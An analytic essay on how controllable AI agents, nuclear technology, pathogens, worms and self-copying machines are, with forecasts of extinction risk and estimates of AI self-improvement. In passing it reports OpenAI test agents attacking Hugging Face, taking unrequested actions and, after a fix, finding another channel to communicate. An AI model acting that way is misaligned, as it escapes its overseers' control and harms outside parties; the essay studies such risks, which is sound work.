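The adoption figures mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. On the same US Census Bureau question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. At that rate of half a percentage point a month, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms. But the survey counts all firms equally, whatever their size, so it understates use among large employers. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

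Capability grew much faster than adoption. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the length of task its models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, has been doubling roughly every four months. Task length and the number of firms using AI are different quantities, but Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a gap of this kind. They say that neither a breakthrough in capability nor a disappointing model should affect how their view is judged.

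Part of the gap may come from unreliability. Narayanan's research group tested models that three leading companies had released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes consistency and detecting wrong answers, improved by only five or ten percentage points. If a model always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a company can give it only those tasks, but if it fails unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, the company has to check its work constantly.

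AI use has spread much faster inside AI companies. Anthropic reports that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. It also reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic has an interest in reporting high figures, and it used its own models to produce the ratings for the second one. But even if the true figures are half as large, Anthropic adopted AI faster than any factory adopted electricity.

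The AI Futures Project predicted this, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) similarly forecast that the labs would automate large parts of their research. This doesn't yet show that AI will become superintelligent. Narayanan points out that "self-improvement" can mean anything from automatically testing small adjustments to replacing the creativity of every AI researcher in the world. He expects progress to be fastest where a computer can check the result, as with speed and efficiency. It is also uncertain whether a shortage of chips would slow a self-improvement loop.

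Narayanan's position has softened, though. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement, and acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. In his July 2026 keynote, he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, and that he takes the companies' plans seriously.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues challenged the prediction about persuasion in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which reported that AI had beaten debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind because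 people often give to charity voluntarily. The objection is fair, but it makes the prediction very hard to test, since no ethics board would let researchers talk people into seriously harming themselves.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They hold that risks arise from deploying AI, not from developing it, so they worry less about the speed of progress in laboratories. But OpenAI was only testing the agents in that attack and had not deployed them. The remedies were better isolation and monitoring, which are ordinary measures, and this supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that control doesn't need a scientific breakthrough. However, one of the richest and most experienced AI developers had failed to apply them.

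## The view that matter versus information is the wrong division

OpenAI failed to isolate and monitor its agents, but both measures are much older than computers. Hospitals isolate infectious patients, and inspectors monitor uranium enrichment plants. Some people conclude that matter versus information is the wrong way to divide technologies by risk. They think danger comes from properties that some physical technologies have and some information-processing systems lack.

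Whether something is matter or information is a poor guide to whether people can get rid of it. PFAS, a family of chemicals used in non-stick coatings and firefighting foam, are matter, but they have spread through rivers and drinking water around the world and nobody can collect them again. The owner of a secret recipe can destroy that information by burning the paper it is written on, if that is the only copy.

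### Six properties

No single author defends the whole list below, but Joy, Bostrom and the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria each rely on several of the properties in it.

1. Self-amplification: one copy or event causes more of the same without anyone's further effort.
2. Cost of a copy: what it takes to make one more when the first already exists.
3. Need for scarce inputs: whether doing harm requires materials, equipment or skills that few people can get.
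4. Ease of detection: how readily others notice that someone is making, spreading or using it.
5. Adaptation to countermeasures: whether it changes in response to attempts to stop it.
6. Possibility of recall: whether people can withdraw it once it is out.

The table scores six things from 0 to 2 on each property, where 2 means the property makes the thing much harder to control. The cost of a copy covers only the thing itself, so a laboratory for using a genome counts as an input. Adaptation covers only what the thing does without its maker's help.

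| | Fission bomb | Refinery | Natural pathogen | Computer worm | Published genome | Goal-directed AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifies itself | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheap to copy | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Needs nothing scarce | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard to detect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Adapts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Hard to recall | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

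Several of these judgements are contestable. A nuclear bomb's chain reaction multiplies enormously, but it ends in about a millionth of a second and doesn't produce a second bomb. Enrichment plants are easy to spot, but a finished bomb fits in a shipping container. A bomb can be recalled before it explodes, as when South Africa dismantled the six it had built. A refinery fire can spread from tank to tank, but only until the fuel runs out. Steel and crude oil are on sale to anyone, though few people can afford enough of them.

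Pathogens score 1 for adaptation because they evolve but don't plan. Doctors notice most outbreaks, though often weeks after they begin. Pathogens score 2 for recall because smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated.

A worm doesn't change by itself, although its author may release a new version. Some worms spread noisily and others stay hidden. Repairs can stop a worm from spreading, but Conficker, which appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers in 2015.

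The genome gets 0 for self-amplification because a file does nothing until someone builds the organism, which takes equipment and practice. It's easy to see that the genome has been published, but not what people do with the file after they download it.

The AI agent is the hardest to score. It could start copies of itself, but each one needs a computer to run on. It gets 1 for scarce inputs because training a leading model takes a huge data centre, but running a copy takes far less. Its owner can log everything it does but may not be looking, as OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows. The agent gets 2 for adaptation because agents that OpenAI launched after a repair found another way to communicate. The owner can switch off the copies it runs but can't withdraw model weights that have leaked.

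The table's most serious omission is the size of the harm. The genome of baker's yeast scores 7, the same as the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. An explosion at a refinery in Texas City killed 15 people in 2005, while most computer worms have killed nobody. The six properties describe how hard something is to control, which matters only if it can do serious damage.

### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers both how easy a technology is to use and how much harm it can do. He begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only an electric current and a metal object between two sheets of glass.

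In this "easy nukes" world, Szilard can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret. The government could ban nuclear physics, but some of the banned physicists would guess the reason. It could ban glass, but broken panes would remain everywhere. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people flee the cities and the police enforce the ban with informants and on-the-spot executions.

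The explosion Bostrom imagines is the same as a real one. He changes only what people need to cause it, so the bomb's scores for scarce inputs and cheap copies would go from 0 to 2. This is strong evidence that a physical technology could be as hard to control as a file.

A defender of the division between matter and information can reply that the example supports it. When the ingredients are in every kitchen, only the knowledge can be guarded, which is why Szilard's world is so frightening. Joy would call this knowledge-enabled mass destruction. The reply is fair, but it means the danger of information depends on how common the ingredients are, which is a fact about matter.

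Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless people greatly change how they govern the world. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He counts scientific ideas, institutions and ideologies as technology, along with machines, so his definition does not separate matter from information. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

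He also gives a comparison that comes close to isolating self-amplification. Suppose five semi-skilled people could make a nuclear bomb of a few kilotons after a year's work. Terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. Now suppose the same five people, with the same amount of work, could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release. The main difference is that the pathogen spreads by itself.

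Other parts of Bostrom's paper suggest that the list of six properties is incomplete. In one scenario, two nuclear powers each know that whoever strikes first will survive, so both have a reason to attack. In another, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is in reality, and billions of people cause a disaster through small, profitable actions. These worlds are dangerous because of the incentives people face, which no row of the table covers.

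The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, questions whether the world is moving in this direction. People often warn that bombs, poisons, germs and hacking are letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but he had yet to see anyone present data showing this trend. This is a good objection to claims about the present, but the data could look flat until the year somebody discovers an easy method of doing such damage.

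### Germs and their mirror images

Pathogens are the hardest case for the division between matter and information because they are matter that carries copyable instructions. Heat destroys a virus particle and a mask can stop it, but neither affects a copy of its genome in a database. Governments officially acknowledge only two laboratories that still hold the smallpox virus, so the particles have nearly all been recalled, but the genome sequence is public and can't be.

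Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which have the same parts but don't fit the same molecules, much as a left hand doesn't fit a right glove. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) examines what might happen if someone built a mirror bacterium, with every molecule reversed.

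Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the pieces that immune cells display to each other, and they didn't reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, mouth and gut, and the immune system usually clears them. If it couldn't clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host, whether human, animal or plant. The viruses that normally infect bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. Mirror bacteria wouldn't necessarily starve, because *E. coli* and many other bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness.

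A mirror copy of a harmless gut bacterium could have the same genetic sequence as the original but be built from molecules of the opposite handedness. It would differ from the original in material rather than information, unlike two identical memory sticks that hold different data. The change in material would make the bacterium dangerous, and its copied genetic instructions would let it spread. Handedness is itself a pattern of atoms, but by that standard so is the difference between two poisons, and hardly anything would count as physical.

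Withholding the sequence would be a pointless safeguard, since databases already hold the ordinary version. Adamala and colleagues instead recommend that nobody make a mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and that governments consider monitoring purchases of the mirror-image building blocks of DNA. These measures control scarce inputs, as uranium controls do.

The scores would also change abruptly once the first mirror bacterium existed. Making it would take large investments and major technical advances, and Adamala and colleagues think it is at least a decade away. In a later article for Think Global Health, two of them give a range of 10 to 30 years. Once made, the bacteria would reproduce using common nutrients. Scientists could engineer them to depend on a substance that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and other people could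 remove it fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients and crops, but nobody could use them to treat every forest and ocean.

This is a forecast about an organism that doesn't exist, and Adamala and colleagues call their analysis necessarily uncertain. But they are more credible than most people who warn of disaster, because most of them were sceptical at first and some had hoped to make the bacteria.

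### Agents and tools

In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Torres (2016) draws the line between tools and agents rather than between matter and information. A tool is any technology that an agent could use to achieve its ends. An agent is any entity that can choose its own actions, "independent of its material substrate", so it could be made of cells or silicon.

Torres compares two worlds. World X has many technologies that could wipe out its inhabitants, who are peaceful and compassionate. World Y has only one, but its inhabitants are warlike. Y is much more likely to destroy itself, although someone who counted the technologies would think X was more dangerous.

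The bomb, the refinery, the worm and the genome are all tools in this sense, although the first two are physical technologies and the last two consist of information. Torres classes a superintelligence as an agent and complains that researchers usually treat it as one more technological risk. Information-processing systems therefore include both tools and agents. The same may be true of AI systems alone, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face chose actions nobody had asked for but were far from superintelligent.

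Torres also separates error from terror. Few people would deliberately kill everyone, because they would have to want to die too, which rules out most states and political terrorists. Many more could cause a disaster by mistake. Even peaceful world X could destroy itself this way, and a mirror bacterium could escape from a laboratory where everyone means well.

The separation helps explain why a worm with a determined author is harder to stop than you would expect from its adaptation score of 0. It works less well for natural pandemics, which need no agent to start them. Torres puts these in a separate category with asteroids and supervolcanoes.

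### Forecasts of extinction by cause

If self-amplification and adaptation matter as much as this view implies, forecasters should rate engineered pathogens and AI as more likely than nuclear war to end humanity. Two well-known sets of estimates offer a rough check.

The first set of figures comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). The second comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts). Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants partly for predicting what the others would say. Rose Hadshar and the institute compared the results with Ord's figures.

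| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | Median superforecaster, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% |

The columns don't measure quite the same thing, because Ord included permanent collapse or dystopia, while the tournament counted only outcomes that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Ord also warned that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Michael Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, thought even that range was surprisingly precise for such a topic.

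Ord and the superforecasters both put AI first, as the view predicts. But they disagree about whether engineered pathogens are more dangerous than nuclear war, a comparison in which self-amplification should matter a great deal. Ord thought engineered pathogens were 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear war was more dangerous by a factor of about 7.

The order also depends on what counts as a disaster. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median superforecaster gave nuclear weapons 4% and AI 2.13%. Dividing the extinction figures by these gives roughly 2% for nuclear weapons and 18% for AI. These are ratios of medians, which no participant forecast directly, but they suggest that the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely to cause extinction. One possible reason is that an AI might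 seek out survivors, which a nuclear weapon can't do.

The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about 8 times the superforecasters' figure. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the experts put extinction from all causes at 6%, which is 6 times the superforecasters' figure. A reader's comment there gives the experts' figure for nuclear war as 0.55%, about 7 times the superforecasters'. The gap is nearly the same for nuclear war as for AI, so a general difference in outlook may explain more of it than any property of AI does. The tournament also found that people who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which fits this explanation.

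Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views through discussion over four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show which property matters. The AI agent scores higher than the bomb in four of the six rows of the earlier table, so a higher figure for AI could reflect any of those four properties. Figures for only four causes can't determine the weights of six properties, because many sets of weights would fit them. The categories also overlap, since some tournament teams imagined AI killing people with engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, which would count as extinction by AI.

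Comparing engineered with natural pathogens comes closest to a controlled comparison, since both spread by themselves and evolve. Ord rated the engineered ones 330 times as dangerous, and the superforecasters rated them about 6 times as dangerous. Both results fit Torres's emphasis on agents, since somebody has to design an engineered pathogen, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on wording. In a survey of the public, estimates of the probability of extinction were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds instead of percentages.

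In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He also noted that language models are not inherently agents, so the AI scenario he had focused on in his book no longer directly applied, though he expected people to build agents out of these models.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) checked the tournament's first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%, but AI did win gold. This is a reason to discount the superforecasters' low figures for AI somewhat. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions, and people who forecast the near future well did not lean toward any particular view of long-term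 risks.

### Whether the properties cluster

The best defence of dividing technologies into matter and information is that the six properties tend to occur together. In the table, the two physical technologies each total 2 and everything that carries copyable instructions totals at least 7, so a thing's group predicts its total fairly well. The properties are also linked, because something that is easy to copy soon exists in many places and is then hard to recall. Bostrom allows for such clues when he imagines inventions as balls in an urn, with textures that hint at whether they are dangerous.

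Six examples are too few to prove this, and different ones would weaken the pattern. PFAS would score much higher than a refinery, and a secret recipe much lower than a published genome. The totals also don't show how each hazard responds to a repair, which is what a safety engineer most needs to know. The worm and the AI agent both score 8, but a repair that permanently blocks the worm may only lead the agent to look for another route.

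The division is least useful when a technology's properties change but its category doesn't. Bostrom argues against research into enriching uranium with lasers, because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant would make bombs easier to build. Language models have already changed in a similar way, from answering questions to carrying out long tasks. The bomb would still be a physical technology and the model is still an information-processing system, but each would need different safeguards from before.

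## Whether copying and self-improvement can outrun material limits

Bombs, computer worms, pathogens and AI agents all amplify themselves to some degree, but we can't infer from that alone how fast they grow or what stops them. Reactor physicists use the multiplication factor, *k*, which is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The same number can be defined for infections or copies of a program.

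*N* events become *N* × *k*^*n* after *n* generations, so the process grows if *k* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If a process starts with 100 events and *k* is 0.9, the next generation has 90 events, the one after has 81, and the process dies out after about 1,000 events in all. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth generation has about 11,700 events.

The speed also depends on how long a generation lasts. The doubling time is the length of a generation multiplied by ln 2/ln *k*, so when *k* is 1.1, doubling takes 7.3 generations. That is nearly three months for a disease that takes 12 days to pass from one person to the next, but less than a ten-millionth of a second for neutrons in a bomb.

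Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million. A limit ten times as high therefore takes only 3.3 more doublings to reach, so a process can soon reach a material limit far above its current size. People who notice the process at 1% of its limit have 6.6 doublings of warning, and those who notice it at a millionth of the limit have 20. Detecting it at one ten-thousandth of the size thus only triples the warning, whereas a doubling time ten times as long gives ten times the warning.

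### The Chicago Pile

The first artificial nuclear reactor was a stack of graphite and uranium under the stands of a Chicago sports field. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei, though most neutrons escape or get absorbed instead. Enrico Fermi's team controlled the rest with cadmium rods, which absorb neutrons. Pulling the rods out raised *k*, the factor by which the number of neutrons changes each generation. On 2 December 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum, *k* reached 1.0006, so 10,000 neutrons in one generation led to 10,006 in the next.

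At that value the reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double. The doubling time was about two minutes, although most neutrons in such a pile last about a thousandth of a second, which would suggest a doubling time of just over a second.

The difference comes from the roughly 0.65% of neutrons that emerge late, released by fragments that decay on average about 13 seconds after the fission. These delayed neutrons raise the average generation time from 0.001 to about 0.08 seconds, so 1,155 generations take about a minute and a half, close to the real figure. Because *k* exceeded 1 by only 0.06%, much less than the delayed neutrons' share, the reaction couldn't grow without them.

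If *k* had been 1.0165, the other neutrons alone would have sustained the reaction, and it would have doubled about every 0.07 seconds. Increasing *k* by 1.6% would have made the doubling time about 1,700 times shorter, and nobody could have reacted in time.

Fermi's team had several ways to stop the reaction. According to Argonne National Laboratory, a physicist named Hilberry stood by with an axe, ready to stop it by cutting a rope. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, Fermi announced at 3:25 p.m. that the reaction was self-sustaining and ordered the emergency rod back in 28 minutes later. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) gives a duration of only 4.5 minutes, possibly because it counts only time at full power.

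The pile was producing half a watt when its operators stopped it with cadmium, long before it reached any natural limit. Another 28 minutes of doubling would have brought it to about 8 kilowatts, and it had no cooling system. The operators never ran it above 200 watts. They could stop it in time because a physical delay gave them minutes to act instead of fractions of a second.

### The Slammer worm

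On 25 January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The 376-byte program fitted in a single packet of data, and each infected computer sent copies to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed. Slammer spread faster than Code Red, a 2001 worm whose infections doubled about every 37 minutes, because it didn't have to wait for a reply from each address as Code Red did.

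David Moore and colleagues, who analysed the worm later that year, found that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. We can roughly reproduce this figure. An infected computer sent about 4,000 packets a second on average. There were about 4.3 billion possible addresses and at least 75,000 vulnerable computers, so one packet in 57,000 reached a new victim. At that rate, each infected computer infected another about every 14 seconds, which gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds.

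At 8.5 seconds per doubling, the Slammer worm would have grown from one infection to 75,000 in about 2 minutes 20 seconds. It took longer because its own traffic filled the network. After about three minutes, infected computers were sending 55 million packets a second, and many connections could carry no more. The worm still reached about 90% of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

At its initial rate, the Slammer worm would have taken 56 seconds to spread from 1% of the vulnerable computers to all of them. That was too little time for anyone to organise a response, so the best protection was a patch Microsoft had released six months earlier.

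The Slammer worm could spread so quickly because it used computers and cables that were already in place, just as a false command to a dam releases water that has already collected. But the worm couldn't add computers to the network. A copying program can take over existing hardware far faster than anyone can build more, and it stops spreading when there is no more hardware to use.

### Freitas's limits on grey goo

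Unlike Slammer, grey goo would have to build a new machine for every copy. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how long such machines would take to convert the Earth's living matter into more of themselves. He started with copying speed alone:

1. The simplest machine that could do this might have about 70 million atoms and two arms, each placing about a million molecules a second. Freitas estimates that it could copy itself in about 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes.
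2. All living things together have a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, 23% of it carbon. Machines made mostly of carbon could therefore reach a total of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms.
3. This is 7 × 10³² times the mass of one machine. If the total grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.718) every 100 seconds, it takes 100 × ln(7 × 10³²), or about 7,600 seconds.

The result of just over two hours assumes that each new part starts work before its machine is complete. If every machine has to be finished first, the process takes 109 doublings of 100 seconds, or about three hours. The difference hardly matters, because the other limits are much tighter.

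The machines would also need time to spread. Carried by wind at 10 metres a second, they would take nearly a month to spread around the world from one place. Someone who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes. The time needed to spread therefore protects much better against an accident than against a deliberate attack.

A shortage of materials could also slow self-copying machines. Existing designs need up to 41 times as much sulphur, relative to their mass, as living things contain. Waiting for sulphur could make copying 41 times slower, which would stretch 7,600 seconds to about three and a half days. Freitas thinks designers could avoid most shortages of some other elements by changing what the machines are made of.

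The machines would be confined to the surface because rock supplies too little energy to run them. Ordinary rock releases less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre through radioactivity, while designs for such machines need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. The machines would use living things as both fuel and raw material. The plants and animals on a square metre of land hold about ten times as much energy as the sun delivers to that area in a working day.

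Using that energy produces heat, which Freitas considers the most restrictive limit. He assumes that building a kilogram of machine releases about 100 million joules, so converting all 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter would release 5 × 10²³ joules. A planet radiates heat into space in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. In his simplified model, an Earth that is 4°C warmer radiates an extra 10¹⁶ watts, about 500 times the rate of human energy use today. At that rate, radiating away the total heat would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months.

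Faster machines would make the planet hotter. If they heated it to 300 kelvin, about 19°C above the model's starting point, the same division would give almost four months. Freitas gives about seven months because he doubles the figure to include earlier rounds of copying that heat would also slow. He doesn't double the 20-month figure, so the two published figures aren't strictly comparable.

In the seven-month case, heat begins to limit the machines when they reach 0.001% of the mass of living things. Starting from one machine, they would reach that mass in under three hours. The last 17 doublings would take the rest of the seven months.

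### Finney and McCluskey's objections

Freitas concluded that people could detect grey goo early and stop it. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, the cryptographer Hal Finney (2000) thanked him for putting numbers into a vague debate but disputed the conclusion. Finney pointed out that the 20-month figure describes machines that stay cool to avoid detection, but that people would surely notice their cities disappearing even if they couldn't detect the heat.

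Finney also thought 100 megajoules per kilogram was too high. By Freitas's own figures, plants use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon, and in theory molecular machines might need as little as 0.1. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven-month estimate falls to about three weeks.

Peter McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, objected more fundamentally that the machines don't have to convert living things to kill them. They could turn 10% of the local living matter into copies of themselves and cut up the rest for later. McCluskey estimated that this would make the destruction spread about ten times as fast, and he saw no reason to think this was the most dangerous strategy available.

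| Assumption | With 4°C of warming | At 300 kelvin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megajoules per kilogram, all living matter converted | 20 months | 7 months |
| 10 megajoules per kilogram, all converted | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| 10 megajoules per kilogram, a tenth converted | 6 days | 2 days |

The bottom row combines the two objections. It is no more certain than Freitas's figures, since nobody has built such a machine, but it shows how much his 20-month estimate depends on his assumptions. McCluskey's objection is the stronger of the two because germs already work this way. A virus can kill a person after turning only a tiny part of the body into copies of itself, so waste heat has never limited an epidemic.

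Both critics also thought Freitas made defence sound too easy once people had detected the machines. McCluskey gave AIDS and wildfires as examples of threats that people can detect early and still fail to contain. One of Freitas's proposed defences would need about 10²¹ tiny robots to inspect every cell of every plant and animal about once a year. Finney replied that anyone who could build this would be far more advanced than people whose grey goo used energy less efficiently than a plant does.

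### Good's argument

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good proposed that intelligence might also grow by improving itself. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

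His argument doesn't require a single program to rewrite itself. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the improvement loop can run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents and computers, as long as the improvements from one cycle help produce more in the next.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, because a better machine can design its successor more quickly only if the next improvement isn't too much harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. If a machine is twice as good at research but the next improvement needs three times as much of it, that improvement will take longer than the last one.

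### The value of r

Economists express this with a number, *r*, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought applied to AI in 2025. *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Software quality here means how much an AI system can do with a given amount of hardware. If doubling the research quadruples the quality, *r* is 2.

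Suppose AI does all the research, the hardware stays the same, and the speed of research is proportional to the quality of the software. Each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the one before, but the software doing that work is 2^*r* times as good. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^*r*, or 2^(1−*r*), times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take, if the first takes a year |
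|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long as the last | 5.8 years |
| 1 | the same time as the last | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long as the last | 20 years |

These are doublings of total research. For doublings of software quality, the factors are 0.89 and 1.19 instead of 0.87 and 1.15, so the conclusion is the same.

When *r* is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite period. If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, that period is 7.7 years. In practice, some limit would end the growth earlier. When *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though machines do all the research. The threshold of 1 therefore matters for *r* much as it does for *k*.

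Most estimates of *r* are close to 1 or span a wide range around it. Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in 2025, with 1.2 in the middle. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources going into research have both roughly tripled each year. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth, from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold when researchers count every part of the process. If research resources still triple, these estimates imply an *r* between 0.4 and 2.1.

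Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that experts disagree because the work so far has used flawed data and models. This is a fair description, because the errors in estimates of *r* aren't small, and even a small error is enough to change the forecast from an explosion to a gradual slowdown.

### Whether computing hardware is a bottleneck

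Even a high *r* might not be enough, because AI researchers also have to test their ideas on computers. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input can replace another. Suppose research uses thinking and computing hardware in equal measure, and the amount of thinking rises a hundredfold while the hardware stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, research effort rises about thirtyfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it nearly doubles, and no amount of thinking could more than double it.

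Eth and Davidson thought a software-driven intelligence explosion was possible even with fixed hardware. One argument for this view is that many capable AI researchers could make better use of the chips by designing experiments more carefully, running more of them on small models and stopping unpromising ones early. Sceptics reply that an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers eventually have to test it at large scale, which takes much more computing power.

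Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and hardware between 2014 and 2024, as wages rose and computing got cheaper. In their basic model, the elasticity of substitution between staff and hardware was 2.58, so thinking could easily replace hardware. In a second model, which counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest AI system, it was −0.10.

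The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all. The two models disagree because each calculation got cheaper, but the largest AI systems grew faster than the price of computing fell, so an experiment on a nearly full-sized system became more expensive. Better algorithms don't solve this because they improve the experiments and the largest systems in the same proportion.

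Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and they acknowledge the data's weaknesses. They had no figures for research hardware in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of what companies used for training, based on one report about OpenAI. A later estimate for the same company and year, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, puts experiments at nine times the final training runs. The size of the ratio doesn't affect the result as long as it stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

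If thinking can't replace experiments, an explosion on fixed hardware would require each new idea to make later ones so much easier that human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Human researchers haven't caused one, and Whitfill and Wu find that requirement fairly implausible. The dispute over hardware may therefore matter more than the exact value of *r*.

People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates how much research an organisation can do if AI has unlimited hardware but people still have to do some of the tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, research capacity can rise to at most 1.8 times what people could do alone when AI does a quarter of the tasks, and 100 times when it does 90%. Capacity is still limited, but a hundredfold increase would speed up research enough to alarm most people.

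### Estimates from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the self-improvement loop is already strong enough to accelerate by itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. By their calculation, progress would become self-sustaining if one extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

They then estimated the actual figure. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, nobody had clearly shown that such models made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

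In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56, and the loop would sustain itself if the product were above 1. They think the engineers were very probably exaggerating, so the true figure may be lower. They also think the effect of each point has been increasing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. An average over the period therefore can't show whether the loop crossed the threshold near the end.

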